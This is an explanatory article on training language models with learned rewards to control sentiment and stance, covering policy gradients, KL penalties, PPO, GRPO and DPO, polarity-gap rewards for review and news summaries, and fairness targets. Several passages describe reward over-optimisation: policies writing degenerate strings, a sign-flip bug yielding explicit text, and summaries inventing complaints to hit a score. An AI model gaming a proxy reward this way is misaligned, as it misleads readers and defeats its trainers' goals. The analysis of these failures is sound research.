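# Steering the sentiment and stance of generated text with learned rewards, and what happens when the reward is over-optimised

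## What does it mean to steer a text's properties with a learned reward?

Steering a language model with a learned reward means training it, by repeatedly scoring what it writes, until its text has the desired amount of some measurable property, such as positive sentiment or a political leaning. For example, a travel site might use a model to summarise a hotel's hundred reviews, in which about seventy guests praise the beds and breakfast and about thirty complain of street noise. The model's summary mentions only the praise, and the site's owners want it to include the complaints too, in roughly the proportion in which guests made them.

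The hotel is invented, but *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports the same fault in summarisers of Amazon product reviews. When most customers were pleased, the models tended to write summaries that were more positive than the reviews. Human writers stayed closer to the reviews' balance of praise and criticism. Lei, Song and colleagues suggest that the cause may be training text that contains more praise than criticism. More ordinary training may not help, because it teaches the model to predict a human-written summary word by word, with no separate term for that balance. The hotel's owners need a score for balance and a way to train the model on it.

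### The training loop

The text-generating model being trained is called the policy. It takes an input x, here the pile of reviews, and generates an output y by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reward model then takes the finished text, often together with the input, and returns a single number. An optimiser adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring texts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable, and the policy generates again. This kind of preference-trained steering starts with *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue passages from books with positive sentiment. Its training runs went through two million episodes of generating and scoring a text.

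Reinforcement learning for robots or games usually involves long chains of actions, each of which changes the situation. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that in the standard setup for language models, one input and one output make up a whole episode, and the reward arrives only at the end. A sixty-word summary therefore gets a single score, and the simpler algorithms credit every token equally, including those that had nothing to do with the summary's balance.

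The reward is "learned" because the reward model is a trained network. Lei and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive review sentences from negative ones and used its predicted probability of "positive" as a polarity score. For political news, they trained another on articles labelled liberal or conservative. Alternatively, people can compare several outputs for the same input, and the reward model learns to score the one they choose higher. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A reward gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring output.

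What the loop maximises is the average reward:

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)]

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, and E is an average over inputs x and the outputs y that the policy πθ would write for them. Ordinary neural network training, which would differentiate the score with respect to θ and adjust θ to increase it, doesn't work here because the score is computed on words sampled from the policy. A tiny change in θ either leaves a sampled summary unchanged or replaces one word with another, so the score of a single text provides no useful gradient.

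The probabilities of the texts do change smoothly, and that is enough. For a given input, J is the sum over all possible texts of πθ(y|x) · R(x, y), and only the first factor depends on θ. Since the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, the result is again an average over sampled texts:

∇J(θ) = E[R(x, y) · ∇ log πθ(y|x)]

This is the policy gradient. R is only a multiplier, so it need not be differentiable and can come from a classifier, a word count or a person pressing a button. The other factor is a sum of token log-probabilities, which a language model already computes.

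Suppose the policy can write only two summaries of the hotel: pure praise, with probability 0.7 and reward 0.2, or a mixed one, with probability 0.3 and reward 0.8. The expected reward J is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the mixed summary, the formula gives a gradient of 0.126. Because the gradient is positive, a gradient ascent step makes the mixed summary more likely.

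Because both rewards are above zero, each update makes whichever summary the policy sampled more likely, and only the average over many samples favours the mixed summary. Trainers therefore subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward, and call the remainder the advantage. With a baseline of 0.38, the mixed summary has an advantage of 0.42 and the praise has −0.18. The expected gradient is still 0.126, but now an update from either summary makes the mixed one more likely.

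### The KL penalty

With nothing to restrain it, this procedure shifts probability towards whichever texts score best. In the toy case, the policy that maximises J writes the mixed summary every time. A real language model can produce an enormous number of texts, and the highest-scoring one may be unreadable. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment without any restraint, the policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

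The standard restraint compares the policy with a reference model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, measures how far the two have separated:

KL(πθ ‖ πref) = E[log πθ(y|x) − log πref(y|x)]

The average runs over texts that the policy writes. The KL penalty is this quantity times a coefficient β, and the full objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(πθ ‖ πref)

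In many implementations, trainers subtract β times the difference between a text's log-probability under the policy and under the reference model from its score, then run the same loop on the result. If a text is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its score drops by about 2.3β.

This objective has a known best policy, which gives each text a probability proportional to πref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). A smaller β gives the reward more influence. Suppose the reference model writes the mixed hotel summary 30% of the time and the rewards are as before. The best policy writes it 33% of the time at β = 5, 59% at β = 0.5, and more than 99% at β = 0.1.

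Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to preserve some variety in the output and to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful. In their sentiment task, labellers judged only the sentiment, so the penalty also had to keep the story coherent and on topic. For some experiments they fixed a KL target in advance and adjusted β to reach it, raising β when the policy had drifted too far and lowering it when the policy had not drifted far enough. The target for sentiment was 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Spread over a 24-token continuation, that makes each chosen token about one and a half times as likely, on average, as it was under the reference model. According to the September 2026 version of Lambert's book, a KL penalty is still the most popular restraint in training on human preferences, though many developers who train reasoning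 models on checkable answers turn it off.

### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms recur in this literature. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO. PPO computes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the previous one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. In a language model, each action is a token. PPO's baseline usually comes from a critic, an extra network that learns to predict the reward still to come.

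*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replaces the critic with a baseline computed from the scores of a group of outputs sampled from the policy for the same input. The version in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty in the objective, whereas PPO-style training usually subtracts it from the reward.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed direct preference optimisation (DPO) in *Direct Preference Optimization*. DPO needs neither a separate reward model nor sampling from the policy during training. It rearranges the best solution given above so that the policy's probabilities, relative to the reference model's, serve as the reward. It then fits these relative probabilities to pairs of preferred and rejected texts with a simple classification loss.

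A numerical score for balance therefore plugs straight into PPO or GRPO. For DPO somebody must first turn the scores into winners and losers.

### Three aims for a property reward

The training loop works the same way whatever the reward measures, so the designer has to decide what counts as a good value. One option is to push the property as high as it will go. In a 2019 experiment that did this, labellers saw a passage from a book with four possible continuations and picked the most positive and happy one. Five thousand such choices were enough to train a policy whose continuations labellers preferred to those of the original GPT-2 88% of the time. They also preferred them 77% of the time to the output of a policy whose reward was a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews. The second result matters because Lei and colleagues, among others, build their rewards from such classifiers.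 However, the labels were noisy. Two labellers picked the same continuation only 38% of the time, where chance would give 25%, and the labellers who judged the result came from the same pool as those who had supplied the training data.

OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a bug that shows how completely the output depends on the reward. The bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty while the researchers were asleep. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text, though still in natural language.

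A designer can instead reward hitting a set target. Lambert's teaching example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. Similarly, the editor of a news digest might want every item to be neutral, with a polarity score of 0.5, however heated the source. Making an item more positive than that would lower the reward.

The travel site instead wants the sentiment of the output to match that of the input, so its reward should shrink as the gap between their polarity scores widens. Lei and colleagues trained a summariser with this kind of reward, along with rewards for content and fluency. In their example, a summary of hiking boot reviews contained only praise before the reinforcement learning. Afterwards it still praised the arch support and traction but added that some buyers reported blisters after a few months.

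The three aims favour different summaries of the same hotel. If its reviews have an average sentiment score of 0.7, a reward for positivity favours a summary scoring near 1, a reward for neutrality favours one at 0.5, and a reward for matching the reviews favours one at 0.7. If the reviews averaged 0.3 instead, only the matching reward would favour a summary with a different score.

### Proxy rewards and gold rewards

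The travel site wants travellers to come away with a fair picture of the hotel, which no polarity score measures. The score is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for that goal. The gold reward is a more trusted judgement used to check the proxy, such as the verdict of people who have read all hundred reviews. Because such verdicts are expensive, researchers sometimes let a stronger model supply them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones on its labels as proxies.

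Early in training, a higher proxy reward usually goes with a better text. Over-optimisation is training beyond the point where this is true, so that the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The hotel summariser might learn, for instance, to end every summary with "Some guests were unhappy", which would get the right polarity score but tell the traveller nothing about the noise. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. An over-optimised policy may score just as well on new hotels, because the flaw is in the measure itself.

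### What ROUGE and BLEU count

Two older scores, ROUGE and BLEU, appear throughout the experiments, sometimes as rewards but more often as checks on content. Both count the words and short word sequences that an output shares with a human-written reference. ROUGE, the usual score for summaries, originally measured how much of the reference appears in the output. BLEU, the usual score for translations, measures how much of the output appears in the reference and penalises outputs that are too short. Researchers were using both as rewards before 2019.

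Neither measures meaning. Suppose the reference is "The rooms were clean but the street was noisy." The false summary "The rooms were clean and the street was quiet" shares seven of its nine words. The true summary "Guests liked the tidy bedrooms and complained about traffic at night" shares only "the". Lei and colleagues also note that a summary expressing only the majority opinion can still earn a high ROUGE score.

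Word overlap and human judgement can rank models in opposite order. Ziegler and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to summarise news articles, using 60,000 human comparisons. This model averaged 28.7 across three variants of the word-overlap metric ROUGE, while a model trained only to imitate human-written summaries averaged 31.1. Yet labellers preferred the first model's summaries to the imitator's 80% of the time, and to the human-written ones 84% of the time. The first model had learned to copy whole sentences from the article. The researchers thought the human-written summaries were better, and concluded that the labellers, who wanted to work fast, had probably been picking whatever was copied.

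## How is a difference in sentiment or stance between input and output turned into a reward?

The most direct way is to score both texts, subtract one score from the other, and reward the policy for keeping the difference small. Lei and colleagues write this as

R = −|polarity(ŷ) − polarity(x)|

where x is the input, ŷ is the output that the policy generated, and polarity(·) is the polarity score, a number from 0 to 1. The quantity between the bars is the polarity distance. If the hotel's reviews score 0.66 and the summary scores 0.95, the reward is −0.29. A summary that also scores 0.66 gets 0, the maximum.

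Before subtracting one score from the other, the designer has to choose a model to score the text, how much text it reads at once, and how to average the results. These choices can change the reward more than the formula does.

### Choosing the scorer

Lei and colleagues built their sentiment and political stance classifiers by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a pretrained language model from 2019. Their polarity score is the probability the classifier assigns to "positive" or, in political news, to "conservative".

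That probability measures how sure the classifier is of the label, which is different from how strong the opinion is. "It was a good hotel" and "It was the best hotel I have ever stayed in" are both plainly positive, so a well-trained classifier might score them 0.98 and 0.99. A sentence could score 0.5 because it is lukewarm, because it praises one thing and criticises another, because it only gives the check-in time, or because it is garbled. A policy rewarded for scoring near 0.5 can earn the reward with any of these kinds of sentence.

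Researchers who collect emotion labels from people measure confidence and intensity separately. In *Emotion Ratings* (2021), annotators decided whether a sentence was emotional, then rated their confidence in that answer, and then rated the emotion's strength. The two may still be related in practice. *Five Psycholinguistic Characteristics for Better Interaction with Users* (2020) reports that, in over 94% of test instances, a classifier for emotional posts gave easy non-emotional cases an 85–99% probability of being non-emotional, and difficult cases 40–60%. The paper suggests using this probability as a measure of intensity. However, a difficult case may be ambiguous rather than mildly emotional, so the result doesn't establish that the probability measures intensity.

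*Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (Briakou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) tests this more directly for formality, comparing two-way classifiers with people's ratings on a seven-point scale from very informal to very formal. The classifiers did well on human-written sentences, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of about 90 out of 100 in English. They did worse on machine-written rewrites as the text approached neutral, and most of the rewrites were close to neutral. In the earlier papers the study reviewed, classifiers and human judges disagreed about the best system 59% of the time. Briakou and colleagues recommend regression models, which predict the degree of formality directly. Sentiment may behave differently, but a reward for matching mixed reviews also has targets in the middle of the scale.

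In *Towards Fine-grained Text Sentiment Transfer*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2019) used a regression model as their scorer. Their data were sentences from Yelp reviews, with the star ratings rescaled from 0 to 1. They averaged the ratings of nearly identical sentences because people use fine-grained ratings inconsistently.

A designer could instead ask a large language model to rate the text from 1 to 9. Licht and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, checked such ratings against a scale built from people's pairwise comparisons. The models' ratings clustered on a few numbers, which differed between models. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) reports a consistent pattern in a model's predictions of people's ratings of an experience from their written comments.

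This bunching is a problem when the rating is used as a reward. If every summary in a GRPO group gets a 7, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from this reward, even if one summary is clearly closer to the reviews. Licht and colleagues fixed this by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. A model that puts 60% on 7 and 40% on 8 then returns 7.4. With this change, direct ratings did as well as or better than pairwise comparisons.

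### What to score and how to average

For product reviews, Lei and colleagues score each sentence, then average the scores over all the review sentences to get the input's polarity and over the summary's sentences to get the output's. For political news, they score each article as a whole and average the scores of articles about the same event, but give the summary a single score.

An average over sentences gives more weight to people who write more. Suppose seven happy hotel guests each write one sentence scoring 0.9, while three unhappy guests each write five sentences scoring 0.1. The average is 0.66 by guest but 0.35 by sentence, so the same reward would favour a mostly positive summary with the first average and a mostly negative one with the second. The travel site wanted to reflect how many guests complained, so it should average by guest.

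The choice of unit also determines which mixtures of opinion the scorer can distinguish. "Breakfast was superb but the traffic kept us awake" contains two opinions but gets one score. The problem grows when the unit is an entire summary, as in the political task. A classifier's score for a text with two liberal sentences and one conservative sentence need not equal the average of the scores it would give those sentences separately. The classifier in that task was also trained on full articles, which are much longer than summaries.

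Taking a difference offers some protection against a bad classifier. If the classifier scores everything 0.1 too high, the error cancels. But guests' reviews are full of slang and typos, and the summary is tidy prose, so the classifier may well make different errors on each.

### Equal averages, different opinions

Now suppose the scorer is perfect and the site averages by guest. Seven reviews score 0.9 and three score 0.1, so their mean is 0.66. A fair three-sentence summary might have two sentences of praise at 0.9 and one about the street noise at 0.1. Its mean is 0.633, so the polarity distance is 0.027.

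Two worse summaries do better because each has a distance of zero. The first has three lukewarm sentences, such as "The rooms were quite nice," that each score 0.66, although no guest held that opinion. The second has sentences scoring 0.9, 0.98 and 0.1. The last is a complaint about rude staff that no guest made, and the slightly inflated praise in the other two brings the mean to exactly 0.66.

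Texts with the same average score can express different opinions. Short summaries make this problem worse. If each of three sentences scores either 0.9 or 0.1, the only possible means are 0.1, 0.37, 0.63 and 0.9. An accurate summary of that length therefore cannot average 0.66, and the policy can only close the gap by slanting its wording.

If all the outputs sampled for an input match its polarity, the distance is zero for each of them. They all get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the policy gets no signal to prefer a true summary to a false one. It is partly useful that the reward stops pushing at this point, because a reward for positivity would keep pushing towards increasingly gushing text. But the reward depends on the output only through its polarity score, so it doesn't constrain content at any distance.

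With a KL penalty, two summaries with equal reward have the same relative probability under the best policy as under the reference model. Suppose the reference model is twice as likely to produce an invented complaint about staff as a true one about noise. If both get the same polarity score, the best policy is also twice as likely to produce the invented one. Training on the polarity gap makes complaints more likely in general, but the reference model's probabilities still determine which complaints appear, so gap rewards need a separate content reward.

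### Comparing distributions or aspects

The lukewarm summary succeeds because averaging hides the split among the guests. One remedy is to compare the full distributions of scores with the Earth Mover's Distance. This treats each distribution as piles of earth along the polarity scale and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance moved. Comparing the ten reviews with the three sentences of each summary gives the following.

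| Summary | Sentence scores | Difference in means | Earth Mover's Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Lukewarm | 0.66, 0.66, 0.66 | 0 | 0.336 |
| Invented complaint | 0.9, 0.98, 0.1 | 0 | 0.053 |

The fair summary now scores highest, and the lukewarm one scores far lower. The summary with the invented complaint comes second, and it trails the fair one only because its praise is inflated. If the policy toned the sentence of praise down to 0.9, the two summaries would tie.

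Mir, Felbo and colleagues (2019) proposed this distance in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* to measure how far a rewrite had changed a sentence's sentiment. They compared it with the usual method, which scores only how well the output fits the target sentiment. Averaged over three systems, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.516 to 0.543 with one classifier and from 0.537 to 0.558 with another, but these gains are smaller than the margins of error. The test also gave the distance little opportunity to improve on the usual method, because they applied it to the class probabilities of single sentences. With only two classes, it reduces to the absolute difference between two probabilities (to which they added a minus sign for changes in the wrong direction). The benefit in the hotel example comes from applying the distance across many reviews. *A Call for Standardization and Validation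 of Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2023) found no other paper that used it.

An option that needs less computation is to keep the mean and add a measure of disagreement. *Statistical sentiment analysis performance in Opinum* (2013) describes a sentiment analyser that sorts a text's sentence scores into a few bins and computes their entropy. The entropy is zero when all the sentences fall into one bin and grows as they spread out. The ten hotel reviews have an entropy of 0.88 bits, the fair summary 0.92 and the lukewarm one 0. Entropy is not enough on its own, since seven complaints and three compliments would also give 0.88, but together with the mean it would show that the lukewarm summary doesn't match the reviews.

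Neither measure would notice if the policy swapped the topics and wrote that guests loved the quiet street and hated the breakfast. For that, the reward has to score each aspect separately:

R = −(1/n) · Σₐ |polarityₐ(ŷ) − polarityₐ(x)|

The sum runs over n aspects such as beds, breakfast and noise. The swapped summary now has a large distance on two of them. The designer also needs a rule for an aspect that appears in only one of the two texts, such as a penalty of 1. That rule would penalise the complaint about staff twice, once for inventing a topic and once for leaving out the noise. This approach requires a second model to identify the aspects, and its mistakes also affect the reward. The reward would still not penalise a summary that blamed the noise on the lift instead of the street.

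### Targets, labels and changes

The other term in the subtraction need not be the input's score. Luo and colleagues rewarded a policy for hitting a target chosen in advance:

R = 1/(|v − φ(ŷ)| + 1)

Here v is the target intensity and φ is the regression scorer. The task was to rewrite a restaurant review at any requested level, from 0 for the most negative to 1 for the most positive, while still talking about the same things. For example, "Tasty food and wonderful service" might become "Plain food, slow service" at 0.3. The reward is 1 when the scored intensity matches the target and falls to 0.5 when the two are as far apart as possible. Because the reward is always positive, Luo and colleagues could take its harmonic mean with a content reward, which was the probability of recovering the original sentence from the rewritten one.

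On 500 test sentences, the average distance between the requested and measured intensity was 0.13 for the policy, 0.18 for the best competing system and 0.07 for rewrites by people. These measurements also came from a regression scorer, so the human ratings are better evidence. On a five-point scale for how well the sentiment matched the request, raters gave the policy 4.09 and the best competitor 3.85.

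When Luo and colleagues left out the reinforcement learning, the average distance rose to 0.22 and the human rating fell to 3.74. Word overlap with human rewrites also fell, from 32.5 to 25.7 on a version of BLEU that counts single words. This ablation removed the sentiment and content rewards together, so the contribution of each is unknown. The policy's network also took the target as an input and favoured words near that intensity, so the rewards were not the only influence on sentiment. Without supervised pre-training, the distance was 0.32 and the output was mostly short strings of common words, so the rewards could not replace a competent starting model. Even the full system could change the content, as when it was asked to rewrite a sentence about beer and food at 0.9 and praised the wine.

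A third reward, which researchers have used in translation, is the probability that a classifier assigns to the source's true sentiment label when it reads the output:

R = P(s | ŷ)

where s is the label, say "positive". This avoids errors in scoring the input, because a person has already labelled it. It looks like a matching reward but isn't one. If a mildly positive source carries the label "positive", the reward is highest when the classifier is certain, so an enthusiastic translation can beat a faithful one. The source's label sets only the direction of the push.

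The last option is to reward the change itself. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*, trained a policy called PARTNER to edit replies on TalkLife, a peer support platform, so that they expressed more empathy. Its main reward was

R = f(ŷ) − f(x)

where x is now the original reply and f is a classifier's empathy score from 0 to 6. The score adds up three components, each worth up to two points: expressing warmth, showing understanding, and exploring the other person's feelings.

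Subtracting the original reply's score in this formula does not affect which edit is best, because that score is fixed before the policy writes anything and the subtraction lowers every possible edit's reward by the same amount. Rewarding change in this way therefore amounts to the first of the three aims, pushing a property as high as it will go. A baseline computed separately for each reply would cancel the subtraction. In Lei and colleagues' formula, the input's score can't cancel, because it is inside the absolute value and determines which output score earns the highest reward. The subtraction in PARTNER is still useful because it gives a negative score to an edit that reduces empathy and zero to an unchanged reply. PARTNER's baseline was a running average over the previous 100 rewards, which came from many different replies, so the subtraction also removed noise due to some replies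 starting out better than others.

Sharma and colleagues added rewards for fluency, for coherence with the rest of the reply, and for relevance to the post it answered. PARTNER raised empathy by an average of 1.64 points, compared with 0.75 for the same model before reinforcement learning. The classifier that provided the reward also measured these gains. Vocabulary became somewhat less varied, with the ratio of distinct words to all words falling from 0.082 to 0.066. Six graduate students in clinical psychology preferred PARTNER's replies to those of four other systems for empathy and for relevance to the post, but they preferred experts' rewrites to PARTNER's about 80–90% of the time.

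### The shape of the penalty, and a 2026 reward for matching confidence

Rewards with the same target can penalise small and large misses differently. For a gap d, the three forms in use compare as follows.

| Gap d | −d | 1/(d + 1) | 1 − d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Adding a constant to a reward changes nothing once the trainer subtracts a baseline, so only the differences within a column matter. Closing a gap from 0.1 to 0 raises the reward by 0.1 in the linear form, 0.09 in Luo and colleagues' form and 0.01 in the squared form. Narrowing it from 1 to 0.9 raises the reward by 0.1, 0.03 and 0.19 respectively. The squared form therefore mainly rewards reducing large gaps and gives almost no reward for closing small ones. That would suit the hotel example, because the fair summary would lose only 0.0007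 for its gap of 0.027, and even a weak content reward could put it ahead.

The squared form appears in a recent gap reward for a different property. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to state a confidence from 0 to 1 after each sentence of an answer, and rewarded them when it matched their actual confidence:

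R = (1/N) · Σᵢ [1 − (cᵢ − gᵢ)²]

N is the number of sentences, cᵢ is the stated confidence in sentence i, and gᵢ is an estimate of the model's actual confidence in it. The estimate comes from sampling more answers to the same question and having another model judge whether each one is consistent with the sentence. If 14 of 20 answers agree with it, 2 are unclear and 4 contradict it, then gᵢ is 0.75, with each unclear answer counted as half. A model that repeats the same mistake every time would get a high gᵢ, so separate rewards cover accuracy and the match between confidence and correctness.

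This method takes the gap for each sentence and then averages the gaps, whereas Lei and colleagues average the scores first and then take the gap. Suppose a model states confidences of 0.9 and 0.1 for two sentences when the true values are 0.1 and 0.9. The averages are equal, but the reward under this method is only 0.36 out of 1. A summariser can't use this method directly, because each sentence of a summary has no particular review to be compared with. Scoring by aspect is the nearest equivalent.

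In a preliminary comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues tried both the linear and the squared gap as rewards. They measured success on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 is the score for always stating the same confidence. The untrained model scored 0.60. Training with the linear reward lowered the score to 0.57, while training with the squared reward raised it to 0.65. This is one small experiment, but it is notable that the squared reward did better, because the measure itself uses absolute differences, as the linear reward does.

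When the target is a single yes or no, squaring the difference also has a mathematical advantage. Suppose a model answers some type of question correctly 70% of the time, and the reward compares its stated confidence c with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under the linear form 1 − d, the expected reward is 0.3 + 0.4c, so the model does best by always claiming certainty. Under the squared form, the expected reward is highest at c = 0.7, which matches the model's accuracy. The same would hold for a sentiment reward whose target was one guest's thumbs up or thumbs down.

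In the full method, the model also predicts how well its stated confidences match its actual ones. Among answers where the two match better than average, training gives extra weight to those where this prediction was accurate. After training on one of ten datasets, Llama averaged 0.77 across all ten without this mechanism and 0.84 with it, while Qwen3-8B averaged 0.51 without it and 0.83 with it. Without the mechanism, Qwen scored 0.75 on the dataset it had trained on but 0.20 on a test of spotting hallucinations, and Liu and colleagues report that training this way often produced gibberish.

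They also dropped a step that can distort gap rewards. GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. If a group consists of the three hotel summaries, with linear rewards of −0.027, 0 and 0, this division gives the fair summary an advantage of about −1.4 and the other two about +0.7 each. A gap ten times wider would give the same advantages.

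## Should the output match its input's stance?

Rewarding a model for closing the polarity gap makes the input's average opinion its target. Three inputs show where that works and where it fails. The first is a set of a hundred shop reviews of an electric heater, of which ninety are favourable and ten report that the cable caught fire. The second is a set of three news articles about one event, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The third is a newspaper column in which one author argues for a conservative policy.

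Researchers have proposed four targets for summaries of such texts: giving each opinion the share it has in the input, using neutral wording whatever the input, giving each side equal space, and preserving one author's view. Suppose a perfect scorer gives each favourable heater review 0.9 and each fire report 0.1. On a scale where 1 is conservative, it gives the three articles 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the column 0.9. The summary should then have these scores:

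| Input | Match the input's average | Always neutral | Equal space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater reviews | 0.82 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three news articles | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opinion column | 0.9 | 0.5 | No second side |

Matching the column's stance means preserving its author's view. The set of news articles is balanced, so the targets coincide, and an experiment on such sets can't show which target is better. Lei and colleagues trained their political summariser on balanced sets. *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (2024) adopted equal representation because its inputs already contained the same number of documents from each group.

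### Proportional shares and the heater fires

The case for proportional shares is that a reader of the summary should get the same picture as someone who read everything. *Summarizing User-generated Textual Content* (2018) adds that far more people see a summary than the posts behind it, so under-representing a group can "severely suppress their opinion". *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) describes the alternative, equal representation, and traces it to the moral idea of redressing undeserved inequalities.

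Proportionality works badly for the heater. Suppose each summary sentence scores 0.9 if it praises the heater and 0.1 if it mentions the fires. Four sentences of praise have a mean of 0.9, which is 0.08 from the target of 0.82. Replacing one of them with a sentence about the fires lowers the mean to 0.7, which is 0.12 from the target, so the summary that omits the fires gets the higher matching reward. With five sentences the two versions tie, and mentioning the fires gets a higher reward only in longer summaries.

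If ten of a heater's hundred reviews report that it caught fire and the other ninety are favourable, the two groups don't contradict each other, because the favourable reviews come from buyers whose heaters have not caught fire so far. If buyers disagreed about the heater's looks, the split itself would be the useful information. But one in ten is an alarming rate for a fire hazard, and a short summary that gave the fires a tenth of its space would mention them only in passing.

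Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, give a formal version of the proportional rule. A summary is fair if, for every group k,

share of summary(k) ≥ τ · share of input(k)

where τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. At their usual setting of 0.8, the fire reports need only 8% of the summary. In a fifty-word summary that is four words, and "some reported electrical faults" would do. They suggest a looser tolerance for product reviews than for politics, and zero where each group merely has to appear. But at zero the formula also passes a summary that omits the group altogether.

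With this measure set at 0.8, GPT-4's summaries of Amazon reviews were unfair 74% of the time. The test is strict because a shortfall in any one of the five star ratings made a summary unfair. Human-written reference summaries often failed too. Adding the definition of fairness to the prompt reduced GPT-3.5's rate of unfair summaries only from 51% to 47%. Users can also replace the input's shares in the definition with any others they choose, so the shop could set a minimum for fire reports.

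Giving positive and negative reviews equal space would devote half the summary to the fires, which suits this heater. But the same rule would devote half the summary to the colour if the only complaints came from ten buyers who disliked it. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, warn that over-representing negative reviews can put customers off good products.

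Their own measure, Equal Coverage, counts the reviews that a summary covers. A model estimates how strongly each review supports each summary sentence, and a review's coverage is the average of those estimates. The summary is fair when the average coverage is the same in every group. One sentence about the fires can cover all ten reports. If every favourable review supported every sentence of praise, the fairest summary would be half praise and half fires. If only a third of the favourable reviews supported each sentence of praise, because some buyers liked the warmth and others the price, the fairest four-sentence summary would have three sentences of praise and one about the fires.

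That works better for the heater than matching polarity does. But ten complaints about the colour would get the same space, because these rules depend only on how many reviews are negative. The shop would need a separate rule for severity, such as stating every reported hazard and how many buyers reported it.

To train for coverage, Li and colleagues removed a tenth of the documents, taking them from whichever group the summary over-represented or under-represented most. The model summarised the reduced sets, and the fairest and least fair summaries became the preferred and rejected examples for a variant of DPO that gives more weight to pairs that correct a tilt across the whole collection. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average unfairness of single summaries fell from 5.14 to 4.53, and the tilt across the collection fell from 1.30 to 0.50. A policy-gradient baseline based on Lei and colleagues' method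 reduced them only to 5.07 and 1.27. Annotators compared 30 pairs of Amazon review summaries and judged the new method fairer than ordinary DPO in 18 and less fair in 9.

### Neutral wording for slanted news

Adjusting shares is less useful to a news site whose sources describe the same facts in loaded language. For this situation, Lee, Bang and colleagues (2022), in *NeuS*, proposed the task of summarising several slanted articles to keep the important information while removing as much framing bias as possible. Framing bias includes loaded words and extra details that sway the reader. They collected 3,564 sets of three articles from AllSides, a website that presents left, centre and right coverage of an event with an expert's neutral summary.

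One set of articles covered a request by Democrats in the US House of Representatives for documents from 81 people and organisations close to Donald Trump. The right-leaning article called the Democrats "desperate", while the left-leaning one listed Trump's sons and son-in-law among the targets. The expert's summary reported the request and what the investigation was about.

An accurate, neutrally worded report of a terror attack is still negative, so it would not get a sentiment score of 0.5. Lee and colleagues therefore measure a summary's polarity relative to that of an expert-written summary. Their metric excludes every word that also appears in the expert's summary, then adds up the emotional intensity ratings of the remaining words that have clearly positive or negative associations. When used to pick the more biased of two summaries, it matched people's judgements 80% of the time.

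By this standard, "ten buyers reported that the cable caught fire" is neutral and "this heater is a death trap" is not. But "some buyers had concerns" is also neutral, so the shop and the news site would still need to check the content. For example, Lee and colleagues' model described the 81 requests in calm language but attributed them to the wrong House committee.

One argument for neutrality is that readers trust it. Harrison (2025) describes a Stanford study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models, and more users trusted models prompted to be neutral. But Lee and colleagues don't claim to produce a "gold standard" neutral text, and they recommend showing a summary with its sources.

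Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Political Bias in Language Models Through Reinforced Calibration*, made neutrality a reward for GPT-2, which was continuing short political prompts. Their more effective version used a classifier, and its reward for each token amounts to

r = −log max(p, 1 − p)

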